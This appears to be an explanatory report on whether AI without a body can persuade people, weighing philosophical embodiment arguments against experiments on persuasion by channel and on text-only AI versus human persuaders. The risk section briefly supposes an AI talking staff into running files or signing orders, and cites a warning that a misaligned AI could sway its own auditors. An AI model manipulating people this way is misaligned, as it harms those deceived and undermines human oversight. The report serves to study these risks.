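# Does lacking a body limit how persuasive AI can be?

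## The claim that persuasion needs a body

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, favours or does through communication, without force or payment. People do it face to face, by telephone and in writing. Since the early 2020s, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also been able to write fluent replies on almost any subject and argue for almost any position. A language model has no body, and in its simplest form, text-only AI, it reaches people only through typed messages.

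Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people are moved by other living people they can see, hear and share a room with. It seems to follow that an AI without a body should persuade poorly, however good its arguments are. The claim is hard to test as it stands, because "body" and "persuade" each cover several things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

### What "bodily presence" can mean

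One meaning of "body" is the *lived body*, the persuader's own body with its needs and feelings. For example, a friend who has had a knee replaced might write a letter recommending the operation. The reader can't see her knee, but she felt the pain she describes.

*Bodily cues* are the speaker's tone of voice, face, gaze and gestures, as a listener hears or sees them. For example, when your brother says on the phone that he is fine, his tone of voice can tell you that he isn't.

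*Co-presence* is being physically in the same place at the same time. Shutting the door on someone collecting for charity is harder than putting down a letter that makes the same appeal.

Persuaders, human and artificial, combine these in different ways:

| Persuader | Lived body | Bodily cues | Co-presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only AI | no | none | no |
| AI that speaks by phone | no | synthetic voice | no |
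| AI with an avatar (an animated face or figure on a screen) | no | synthetic voice and face | no |
| Robot in the room | no | voice, face or gesture, depending on the robot | yes |
| Person who types | yes | none | no |
| Person on the phone | yes | voice | no |
| Person on a video call | yes | voice, face, some gesture | no |
| Person at the door | yes | all of them | yes |

A text-only AI and a person who types differ only in the lived body column, so comparing them is the cleanest test of whether a lived body matters. The comparison is imperfect because they also differ in writing speed and in how much they know. A text-only AI and a canvasser on the doorstep differ in every column, so a gap in persuasiveness between them, in either direction, would not show which difference caused it.

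"Persuasion" also has more than one meaning. It can refer to *attitude change*, a shift in how far someone agrees with a statement, as when a commuter reads an article about congestion charges and becomes a little less hostile to them. It can also refer to *compliance*, which is doing what another person asks, whether or not one's opinion has changed. A householder might give a lifeboat collector two pounds, mostly to end the awkwardness, and think no differently of the charity. Both kinds of persuasion require someone to listen or read first. The householder might throw away a leaflet unread but give two minutes to a neighbour who brings the same leaflet to the door. A body may matter a great deal for getting those two minutes, but hardly at all for judging whether a congestion charge would cut traffic.

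### The embodiment argument

The philosopher Dreyfus (2009), a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, asked in *On the Internet* what people lose when they deal with one another at a distance. He used "body" broadly to include arms and legs, the moods that make things matter to us, our place in a particular situation, and our exposure to disappointment, injury and death.

Two of Dreyfus's observations bear on persuasion. First, he wrote that a person at a party can hardly help sharing its elation or gloom, whereas someone watching by video link probably would not, and that mood governs what people find important or relevant. He thought this was why theatregoers paid around $60, five times the price of a film, to be in a room where actors and audience respond to each other. Second, he doubted that designers could reproduce face-to-face conversation by adding one channel to another.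 He cited the roboticists John Canny and Eric Paulos, who held that people talking in person rely on a subtle mixture of eye movement, head motion, gesture and posture.

Dreyfus also suggested that to trust someone, you have to be in a room with them, where they could hurt or humiliate you, and see that they do not. His example was two chief executives who will not merge their companies after any number of teleconferences, but who make the deal over dinner after several days together. He conjectured that such trust draws on the security a baby feels in its caretaker's arms. These are anecdotes and conjectures, and Dreyfus hedged them. He granted that nobody needs to shake the mail carrier's hand to trust that the mail will come. The trust he thought depends on bodily contact is trust that another person will look after our interests, even if they must sacrifice some of their own. He also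 allowed that telepresence (the sense of being with someone through technology) supplies some of this trust, in "a much-attenuated sense".

*Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) comes from the enactive school of cognitive science, which treats thinking as something a living organism does in its dealings with the world rather than as computation inside a head. The paper defines social interaction as a coupling between at least two autonomous agents who regulate that coupling, so that the encounter takes on a pattern of its own, and who remain autonomous throughout. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may keep stepping to the same side even though neither wants to. Participatory sense-making occurs when people coordinate their understanding in such an encounter and meanings arise that neither would have reached alone.

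One example in the paper, from the philosopher Gregory Currie, comes close to persuading with the body. Janet arrives with John at their holiday house, stands at the open window and breathes in the air so that he notices. Without stating anything, she gets him to see the place as she sees it, which she could hardly have done by listing reasons. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* (Fuchs and De Jaegher, 2009), a later work in the same school, lists the bodily ingredients as bodily resonance, the attunement of feeling, coordinated gestures, and facial and vocal expression.

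The theory is hard to apply to machines because of its condition about autonomy. An autonomous system, in this sense, consists of processes that sustain one another, so that each would tend to run down without the rest. Living organisms are the model case. De Jaegher and Di Paolo write that if one party to an encounter loses its autonomy, the other is left dealing with "a tool, an object, or a problem". A language model does not sustain itself as an organism does, so on a strict reading, a person chatting with one is using a tool and is not in a social interaction. This is an inference from their definition. They also allow for forms of autonomy above the level of metabolism, so a looser reading is possible.

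Their theory does not require a shared room. They describe an experiment in which a baby and its mother interacted over a pair of television monitors. The baby was content while the link was live but became upset when the researchers switched to a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier, which had the same face and voice but did not respond to the baby. In another experiment, by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, two blindfolded people who could not hear each other and shared only a virtual tape each moved a cursor along it and felt a touch signal whenever the cursor crossed something. Each cursor had a decoy that copied its movements exactly, but the two people could still find each other because contact stayed stable only when both were searching.

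Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher at Heidelberg, asked in *The virtual other* (2014) whether empathy can be separated from immediate, embodied contact with others. In *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that consciousness depends on the processes that keep a body alive, as hunger, thirst and pain show, and that programs therefore experience nothing. In his view, when Sophia, a humanoid robot with a mobile face and a modulated voice, says that something makes her happy, no one feels that happiness. Her words are mere sounds, and even less than a parrot's, since a parrot at least experiences the noises it makes.

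Put together, these ideas yield an argument:

1. People come to trust and affect one another through their bodies, by sharing moods and by being vulnerable to each other in the same place (Dreyfus).
2. People make sense of the world together in live encounters between autonomous agents, each of whom can steer the encounter (De Jaegher and Di Paolo).
3. An AI system is not alive, feels nothing and has nothing at stake, so it can be neither vulnerable nor autonomous in the required way (Fuchs, extended by the definition of autonomy above).
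4. A speaker who lacks these things moves people much less than a speaker who has them.
5. Therefore an AI without a living body persuades poorly.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of these authors draws the conclusion about AI persuasion in the works discussed here, and none of them proposed premise 4. Dreyfus was writing about video links between people. De Jaegher and Di Paolo were explaining how people understand one another, and a person can understand someone without being persuaded by them.

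Fuchs himself gives reasons to doubt premise 4. He writes that people almost necessarily hear a human-like voice as the expression of an inner life, and that it takes effort to remember that a machine has none. He cites a newspaper report that dementia patients formed a relationship with a care robot surprisingly quickly, and he warns of a "digital animism" in which people stop caring whether the thing that answers them is alive. Researchers call the listener's sense of dealing with someone rather than something *social presence*, and on Fuchs's account machines can produce it even though no one is there. So listeners may not register what the speaker lacks, and premise 3 could be true without having any effect on them.

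Books are also evidence against the argument. A pamphlet by an author who died two centuries ago can still win converts, even though its readers can't hear the author, see their face or share a room with them. A defender can fairly answer that the author was once alive and wrote as someone who had been hungry or afraid. But the defender then concedes that neither bodily cues nor co-presence is necessary, and the argument rests entirely on the author's experience of living in a body.

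*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) separates the content of a message from its delivery and reviews the main theories of how listeners process both. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who are motivated and able to think weigh the arguments (the central route). Other people rely on surface features such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments (the peripheral route), and the opinions they form tend to fade sooner. If a face and a voice work mainly as surface features, a persuader without them loses influence mostly over inattentive listeners, and that influence would not have lasted long. In a rival theory, the Unimodel, listeners use a single process that treats both arguments and cues as evidence. A steady gaze is then one more reason to believe, and a persuader without a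 body could make up for its absence with enough good reasons of another kind.

A follower of Dreyfus would say that both theories misplace the body's role in persuasion. If mood determines which considerations seem relevant to a listener, it affects persuasion before the listener starts weighing them. Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. If Dreyfus is right, the same arguments should shift people's views noticeably more when a person in the room delivers them.

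### Why it matters for AI risk

People often respond to warnings about dangerous AI by objecting that a program without a body cannot do much, since it has no hands and someone can switch it off. The usual reply is that it can act through people, for example by talking an employee into running a file or an official into signing an order. If persuasion needs a body, as the embodiment argument claims, this reply fails, because an AI without one could not persuade people to act for it.

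Others expect AI to be very good at persuading people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast in October 2023 that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats manipulation as one of the risks of general-purpose AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in typed conversation. It warns that a campaign with the best system could defeat a rival with the better case, that scammers and propagandists would need fewer human workers, and that an AI with misaligned objectives, meaning aims its makers did not intend, could sway the people whose job is to audit it.

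Fuchs calls warnings of a machine takeover nonsensical because he thinks machines have no will of their own, not because he thinks they persuade badly. But he expects AI to shift power towards the companies that own it, and he fears that people will voluntarily hand over more and more decisions to it. That fear makes sense only if people readily give weight to AI output.

Even good evidence that people persuade better in person than an AI does, conversation for conversation, would not by itself sustain the objection, because an AI can hold far more conversations. Suppose a canvasser speaks to thirty people a day and wins over one in ten, or three people. A chatbot that talks to a million people and wins over only one in a hundred still wins over ten thousand. Scale matters less when a plot depends on one particular official, because the odds in a single conversation are then what count, and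 repetition helps less. The objection also doesn't address what an AI might do by paying people or operating computers, neither of which is persuasion.

### How researchers measure persuasion

The standard tool is a randomised experiment. For example, researchers might ask 200 people how far they agree, from 0 to 100, that cities should charge cars to enter the centre. A computer then randomly assigns them to two groups. The treatment group talks with a persuader who argues for the charge, while the control group has a conversation of similar length about something neutral, such as gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again.

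Say both groups began at an average of 40, and the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The effect, in percentage points (pp), is

effect = mean after treatment − mean after control = 52 − 43 = 9 pp.

The treatment group rose by 12 points, but the control group rose by 3 without hearing anything about cars, perhaps because people drift when they answer the same question twice. Subtracting the control group's mean change removes that drift. Random assignment is also needed because, if people chose their own group, those who were already softening might prefer the conversation about the charge, and the researchers would credit the persuader with a change that would have happened anyway.

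A 9 pp effect is an average change, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone might have moved 9 points, or 30% of people might have moved 30 points while the rest didn't move. The estimate is also uncertain. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 2 to 16 pp. Using larger samples or adjusting for each person's first rating narrows the interval.

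To compare an AI persuader with a human one, researchers add a third group that talks with a human. If that group ends at 48, the human effect is 5 pp and the AI's advantage over the human is 4 pp. The control mean cancels out of that comparison, but researchers still need it to tell whether both persuaders worked well or both barely worked.

Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant rate one of ten positions on British policy, then randomly assigned them in real time to type with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. Because a rating cannot stand in for a donation, the researchers tested compliance in a separate study by counting the real money people gave to a charity. Neither measure shows whether an AI could get people to listen in ordinary life, because people who enroll in a study have already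 agreed to listen.

### What would count against each premise

If Premise 1 is true, people will not take serious risks on the word of someone they have never met in person. The premise would be doubtful if human persuaders who moved from the doorstep to the telephone, and then to typed messages, remained almost as good at raising money or winning people over to something against their immediate interest. Shifts of opinion on a policy are weaker evidence, because a reader can check an argument about traffic without trusting the person who makes it, and Dreyfus never claimed that all trust needs a body.

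As a claim about persuasion, premise 2 would be weaker if a fixed text persuaded people as much as a live exchange with the same content. If the live exchange persuaded people more, even when their partner was a machine, then responsiveness would matter, as De Jaegher and Di Paolo would expect, but the partner's autonomy would not.

No persuasion experiment can test premise 3. Refuting it would take evidence that some AI system feels something or has something at stake, and Fuchs would not accept fluent behaviour as such evidence. This report does not need to settle that dispute, because the question about persuasion stays open even if he is right.

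Experiments can test Premise 4 directly, but each comparison tests only part of it. If text-only AI changes opinions and draws donations as well as people who type, then a persuader doesn't need a lived body to do those things in writing. That result wouldn't show whether a voice, a face or physical presence matters, because the people typing couldn't use them either. Testing those requires comparing AI with people who speak, appear on video or come to the door, while keeping the arguments as similar as possible. A lived body can also affect persuasion in two ways, by shaping what the persuader thinks to say or by changing what the listener believes about the speaker. Experiments that hide the machine's identity test only the first. To test the second, researchers have to give all listeners the same words, but tell some that they are talking with a machine and others that they are talking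 with a person.

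## What voice, face and shared space add when people persuade people

Experiments in which people persuade other people show how much voice, face and shared space add to persuasion. Every persuader has a lived body, and the researchers vary only whether the listener can hear them, see them or share a room with them. If these add a great deal, a text-only AI starts at a disadvantage that it has to make up in some other way.

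Being in the same place helps a lot when the persuader wants a favour. Voice and face have much smaller measured effects on opinion change, and under some conditions they make persuasion less effective.

### Asking in person

In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire for no pay. The researchers randomly assigned 26 students to ask in person on campus and 19 to ask by email from their university accounts. The two scripts were as similar as possible, and the email stated that the sender was a fellow student, which a passer-by could see. On average, 7.15 out of ten strangers agreed in person, compared with 0.21 out of ten by email, or about 186 of 260 people compared with 4 of 190.

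The gap of 34 to one probably has more to do with attention than with faces. A passer-by will almost certainly notice a student who stops them with a stack of questionnaires, whereas an email can sit unopened. The researchers counted an email as successful only if the recipient completed the online questionnaire, so the results don't separate people who refused from people who never saw the message.

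Their second study comes closer to separating the two. Sixty students asked people to correct the grammar in a document for free, but only after those people had agreed to fill in a one-page questionnaire for a dollar. On average, 5.43 people in seven agreed in person (78%), against 2.43 in seven by email (35%). Asking in person therefore roughly doubled the success rate among people who were already paying attention.

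The email figure is shaky, though. A technician sent 210 emails, but only 44 people completed the paid questionnaire, and the researchers drew repeatedly from those 44 to simulate a full group. If about a third of the 44 agreed to the favour, that is roughly 15 of the 210 people emailed. Most of the others dropped out before the favour came up. The students on campus kept approaching people until seven had accepted the paid part, so their 78% also leaves out early refusals.

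In a later paper, *Should I Ask Over Zoom, Phone, Email, or In-Person?* (2022), Roghanizad and Bohns studied requests to friends instead of strangers and compared more channels. Reynolds (2022) describes the design in *Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email*. In the first experiment, each participant asked five friends to proofread half a page, using a set script and one of five channels, assigned at random. The second experiment compared email with audio and video calls. The success rates below come from Shine (2022), *Workers are underestimating the power of in-person communication*, except for the email rate, which comes from *Need a favor?*, a report by the Utah news station KSL.

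| Channel | Friends who agreed |
|---|---|
| In person | about 80% |
| Video call | 57% |
| Recorded audio message | 49% |
| Audio call | 44% |
| Recorded video message | about 40% |
| Email (second experiment) | about 30% |

In the first experiment, 144 people made requests. If they were spread evenly over the five channels, each rate is based on about 145 requests, and chance could easily produce gaps of 11 or 12 points. The difference between video and audio calls is therefore barely worth interpreting, and *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021), an account of the research at Cornell University, reports that video had no clear advantage over audio. Live calls also did not reliably do better than recorded messages. The video call did better than the video message, but the audio call did slightly worse than the audio message.

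The 23-point gap between asking in person and asking by video call is too large to dismiss in this way. A video call includes a live voice and face, so the gap suggests that sharing a space adds something. But the gap may also arise because people who must ask in person can only ask friends they are able to meet, who may be their closest friends and so more likely to agree. The 50-point gap between in-person requests and email calls for even more caution, because no experiment tested both.

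The people asking had not expected these results. In the study with strangers, students about to send emails predicted 5.5 successes in ten, and those about to ask in person predicted 5.1. People are evidently poor at guessing how much a channel matters, which is a reason to distrust arguments based on intuition, on either side, about whether persuasion depends on having a body.

### Why a yes in person is not a change of mind

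Vanessa Bohns, the psychologist who co-wrote both papers, thinks people often agree to things they would rather not do because saying no feels bad in the moment. She told KSL that someone who refuses in person has to look the other person in the eye and often has to find the words on the spot. With an email, they have time to compose a polite refusal, or they can ignore it. She also advised people who want an honest answer to ask by phone or email, since a friend who feels cornered may say yes and regret it.

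This is an explanation of compliance. On Bohns's account, a friend who agrees to proofread half a page may not have weighed the pros and cons of helping. The explanation also implies that the harder it was for someone to refuse, the less we can infer from their yes about what they think.

Awkwardness may not fully explain why asking in person works better than email. In the second study with strangers, Roghanizad and Bohns asked the people who had received requests how they felt. People reported more discomfort at refusing in person than by email, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations (SDs, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). The difference was 2.86 SDs for trust in the person asking and 1.31 for empathy. These figures are so large partly because the researchers first averaged the answers of seven people for each student, and averages vary less than individuals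 do. Their order is still informative, and the channels differed most in trust.

That gives some support to Dreyfus, who held that trust comes from being in a room with someone. But he had in mind trust that a person would sacrifice something for you, while Roghanizad and Bohns describe recipients who were suspicious of an email from a stranger and wondered whether it was genuine. People also rated their trust after they had agreed or refused, so some of those who had just agreed to work for nothing may have then decided that the student must have been trustworthy.

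Both papers deal with small, free favours. They don't establish whether a shared space would also double the number of people who hand over money or sign something that could get them fired. A bigger request presumably gives people more reason to refuse without making refusal much more awkward.

### Hearing the speaker

Researchers can study voice without the pressure of a request by having some people read a statement and others hear it. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, filmed six people explaining their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. They had 297 others watch the film, hear only its sound, or read a transcript. The audience compared the speaker with the average person on traits such as being rational, sophisticated and adult, using a scale from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more).

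People who did not share the speaker's opinion gave an average rating of 0.06 after reading the transcript, 0.63 after hearing the sound alone and 0.82 after watching the film. Voice made opponents seem more like thinking people. The further gain from seeing the face was too small to distinguish from chance. Two more experiments, with supporters of rival candidates in the 2016 American primaries and presidential election, showed the same pattern. In both, the speakers also wrote out their reasons, and those statements did no better than transcripts, so the transcripts' lower ratings were not simply due to transcribed speech reading badly.

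This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because someone can think better of an opponent and still disagree. But the primaries experiment, which had an audience of 607 people, also asked some questions about persuasion. Among people who disagreed with the speaker, answers on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 2.49 for those who heard the voice and 2.10 for those who read the words, a difference of 0.29 SDs. Again, seeing the face had no detectable additional effect.

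Even that figure probably overstates how far voice moved opinions. Schroeder and colleagues call the four questions exploratory. Two asked for judgments about the speaker: how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were. The other two asked people how persuasive the message was and how much they thought their beliefs had changed, but the study did not compare their opinions before and after. The paper also reports that voice affected these answers by making the speaker seem more human. However, both the measure of humanness and the measure of persuasion include rationality, so some of the link between them comes from that overlap.

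Earlier experiments show that the voice need not belong to the person whose words it speaks. *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015) found that evaluators were more interested in hiring a job candidate when they heard the candidate's pitch than when they read it. This held even when trained actors or ordinary adults read aloud pitches that the candidates had written. Adding video made no difference to the evaluations. The actors hadn't had the candidates' experiences, so the effect can't depend on hearing the person who had them. It comes from bodily cues, and the speaker's own experience seems not to matter.

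But not every voice helps. In the last experiment of their 2017 paper, Schroeder and colleagues ran eight of the political speeches through text-to-speech software of the time and told listeners that someone had been asked to read the speech aloud. Listeners who disagreed with the speaker rated them lower on traits such as warmth and openness (−0.04) than readers of the transcript did (0.41). On traits to do with thinking, ratings for the synthetic voice fell between those for the real voice and the transcript, and did not differ clearly from either. So listeners take something from intonation and pace, and a voice that lacks them can make a speaker seem less warm than a transcript does. The experiment did not measure whether anyone was persuaded.

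### Seeing the speaker

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments on voice and face, which tested 72 video clips on 7,609 Americans. The first study used 48 political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

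They measured whether people believed the events in the clip had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had really said public colleges should be free. They separately measured whether people agreed with the message, in this case that public colleges should be free.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
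| Agreement with the message, video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, video's advantage in agreement is 2 to 3 points. An advantage above 4 points (0.16 standard deviations) is very unlikely in either study. Across individual clips, video's largest gain in agreement was smaller than its smallest gain in belief. People treat video as evidence that something happened, but it gives them little more reason to agree with what the speaker wants.

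The word "minimal" in the paper's title is fair in absolute terms, but the last row of the table shows a large relative effect. Reading a transcript of an advertisement moved people by only 0.07 SDs, and adding sound and pictures about doubled that. Because none of the messages was strong, the experiments can't show whether video doubles the effect of every message or adds 2 or 3 points whatever the message. Doubling would matter a great deal for a persuader who can move people by 10 points in writing, but an extra 2 or 3 points would not.

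Two features of the design suggest that the real advantage is smaller. A transcript with descriptions of the pictures is dull to read, as Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and someone writing to persuade would do better. Political advertisements also use music, footage and editing, so bodily cues can account for only part of what video added.

In this experiment, video was hardly better than text at holding people's attention. Watching instead of reading raised their interest in learning more about the subject by only 0.01 SDs in both studies. This result doesn't show which format would be more likely to stop someone who is scrolling past.

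Older experiments suggest why the average advantage is so small. Chaiken and Eagly (1976), in *Communication modality as a determinant of message persuasiveness and message comprehensibility*, gave people an easy or a difficult version of a persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The easy version was most persuasive on video, then audio, then writing. The difficult version was most persuasive and best understood in writing. Readers can slow down and reread a hard passage, which they can't do while a tape is playing.

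In *Communication modality as a determinant of persuasion* (1983), the same psychologists varied how likeable the speaker was. A likeable speaker persuaded people more on tape than in writing, while the reverse was true of an unlikeable one. Chaiken and Eagly argue that voice and face make the audience think more about the speaker, so the speaker's character matters more. On this account, a visible body strengthens whatever impression the speaker makes, including a bad one. The gains and losses would partly cancel when averaged over many speakers and kinds of argument.

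### Conversations at the door

De Jaegher and Di Paolo consider it essential that both people can influence how an encounter goes, which tapes and transcripts don't allow. Door-to-door canvassing does allow it, and the two people also hear and see each other in the same place. If having a living person in front of you makes arguments work, the effect should appear in canvassing.

The best-known success is Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In an experiment with 501 Miami voters, 56 canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes at voters' doors. With a randomly chosen group, they discussed prejudice against transgender people and encouraged voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. With the rest, they talked about recycling. The first group was still less prejudiced three months later. This kind of conversation, in which the canvasser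 listens without judging and both sides share personal stories, is called *deep canvassing*.

Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers persuaded people, so a persuader did not need to have lived through the experience under discussion, although every canvasser could draw on some experience of being judged. The experiment doesn't show what talking in person added, because nobody had the same conversation remotely.

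*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The first, about unauthorised immigrants, compared a face-to-face conversation built on arguments alone with the same conversation plus an exchange of personal stories. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The version with stories reduced hostility by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted at least four months.

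Voters in both groups spoke with someone at their door, whose face they could see and who could respond to them, but in one group the conversation made no measurable difference to their opinions. Bodily presence was not enough to make weak arguments persuasive. A follower of Dreyfus might reply that the body matters when people tell stories. Telling a stranger about a time you were humiliated makes you vulnerable to them, and perhaps the story only persuades them if they can see your face as you tell it.

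Evidence from telephone calls somewhat weakens that reply. Kalla and Broockman found that conversations of this kind also reduced prejudice by phone, which shows that exchanging stories can work through voice alone. They did not randomly assign the same voters to the doorstep or the phone, so the result doesn't show that calls work as well as visits.

Non-judgmental listening may not be needed either. In *Listen for a Change?*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) arranged video conversations of about ten minutes with roughly 1,500 people, again about unauthorised immigrants. The persuaders told a personal story, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also listened skilfully and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted for weeks. Good listening made people think better of the persuader but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

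This fits what Schroeder and colleagues found for voice and Wittenberg and colleagues found for video. Something about the encounter improves the audience's view of the speaker, or makes them more likely to believe the speaker is real, but changes their opinion on the subject only a little. The finding also counts against a strong reading of premise 2, on which people are persuaded by an encounter that both sides shape. The evidence is limited, because even the persuaders who did not practise skilled listening were live people on a screen. Santoro and colleagues tested whether skilled listening adds anything to a good story told live, but not whether the story would have worked as well in a recording or on paper.

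### What this predicts for a persuader without a body

Lacking a body should make AI only slightly worse at changing opinions. If text-only AI loses only what a written message loses to a video of the same message, it starts about 2 or 3 points behind on a 0 to 100 scale, and modestly better arguments could make up for that. The gap should shrink or reverse when the argument is hard to follow, since difficult material persuaded better in writing, and it should widen when the argument is simple and the human rival is likeable. Judging by the canvassing results, arguments alone may fail to reduce prejudice towards a group of people, whoever delivers them, so an AI that only argues could do badly there even if it had a body.

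Lacking a body should handicap AI much more in getting people to comply with requests. Among people who were already paying attention, requests by email succeeded less than half as often as requests in person, even though recipients believed the emails came from a human who might be disappointed by a refusal. If Bohns is right about why people say yes, a request from an acknowledged machine should carry even less pressure, unless people also feel bad about letting a machine down. Getting people's attention in the first place should be harder still. An unsolicited message from a stranger got back 4 questionnaires out of 190, and nothing in the evidence on human persuaders suggests that better wording would have brought in most of the others.

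These predictions concern human rivals who can use their bodies. The debaters and canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had to type. If being there in person affects donations as it affects small favours, a canvasser who asks for money at the door should do far better than the same canvasser typing. An AI that beats the typing canvasser could still lose to the one at the door.

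## Text-only AI against human persuaders who also type

A human persuader who has to type can't use their voice, face or physical presence. They keep only what living in a body has taught them to say. Several research teams have compared text-only AI with people in this position, from untrained volunteers to world debating champions. AI did about as well as ordinary people in some experiments and better in others. In the one large test against experts, it did clearly better.

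### Level with ordinary people

Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were about as persuasive as humans on average, but that those matched against professional debaters fell short. Language models came closer to human performance. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bai and colleagues in which messages written by language models changed attitudes to smoking and gun control about as much as messages written by people.

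Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions on disputed Israeli policies, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Some participants then discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, either with another person or with a bot built on GPT-4. Others read a paragraph on each question, written by a person or by a model. Everyone knew in advance which kind of partner they had. People who talked with the bot changed their answers to 19.2% of the questions, and people who talked with a human changed 23.6%. Among readers, the figures were 18.4% for machine-written paragraphs and 21.2% for human ones.

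Havin and Kleinman found no significant difference between any of these groups, but a sample this small could easily miss one. Each group had 50 people answering five questions, and on Telegram people changed 48 answers after talking with the bot and 59 after talking with a human. If we treat the answers as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a human lead of about 12 percentage points to an AI lead of about 3. Some of the changes would presumably have happened anyway, but the study had no group that answered twice without reading or discussing anything, so it can't show how many. The human partners also had no instructions to persuade anyone, while the bot had instructions to be assertive. The experiment does show that people who know they are typing with a machine still change their answers, and more often when it disagrees with them.

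Walter (2025) came closer to holding the arguments constant in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*. In his second experiment, he asked Americans whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year, and kept only those who leaned one way or the other. One group chatted with GPT-4o, which tried to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. Another group chatted with a participant from the opposite side, who had the same goal and could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. The AI and the human persuaders had the same list of arguments, and a third group only read that list.

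The three groups, each with about 280 people, ended up at similar distances from the middle. People who chatted with the AI or read the list moved reliably towards it, but those who chatted with a human moved too little to distinguish from chance. This experiment also had no untreated group, so it is better evidence of how the three methods compare than of how well any of them works.

Reading a list persuaded people at least as well as a live exchange with another person. This counts against premise 2 of the embodiment argument, about live encounters, as a claim about persuasion. Participants enjoyed the AI chat most and felt it best addressed their own concerns, but neither feeling predicted who would change their mind once Walter controlled for how much they had learned and how much they trusted the source.

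Both experiments restricted the AI in ways that matter for the comparison with people. In Havin and Kleinman's experiment, a second model shortened each of the bot's messages and matched it to the participant's style. In Walter's, the AI worked from the same ten arguments as everyone else. An AI that can write at length and draw on everything it has learned might be more persuasive than these results suggest.

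### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each person a side and an opponent, who was either another participant or GPT-4. Both sides typed an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the opponent's side.

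When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). A simpler analysis put its advantage at 0.36 points on the 1 to 5 scale, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, too small a difference to rule out chance. Humans who received the facts did no better than humans who didn't.

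Salvi and colleagues originally also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The estimated difference is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the data are also consistent with no difference. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 beat people at this task when it had the personal facts, but not that the facts were the reason.

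The human persuaders set a low standard. Nobody paid them to win, and the people they debated tended to finish more attached to the side they had just argued for. The same happened with GPT-4 unless it had the personal facts. GPT-4 also had less room to argue, because its instructions allowed only one or two sentences at each stage and the humans wrote more.

### A quiz with money on the answers

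In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. The rest chatted during it with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, and knew that their partner could be a person or an AI. For each question, a computer assigned the persuader either the right answer or the wrong one to argue for. To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers paid them when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

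Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues call this compliance, but someone who stands to lose money by choosing wrongly has probably come to believe the answer, so it is closer to a change of belief than to a favour. Because people would have got many of the questions right without help, it is easier to see each persuader's influence in the scores:

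| Quiz taker's partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's false arguments therefore lowered scores by 15 points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. The human persuaders had bodies and had presumably spent years watching others lie and get caught, but in a typed chat that experience did not make them better than Claude at deceiving strangers.

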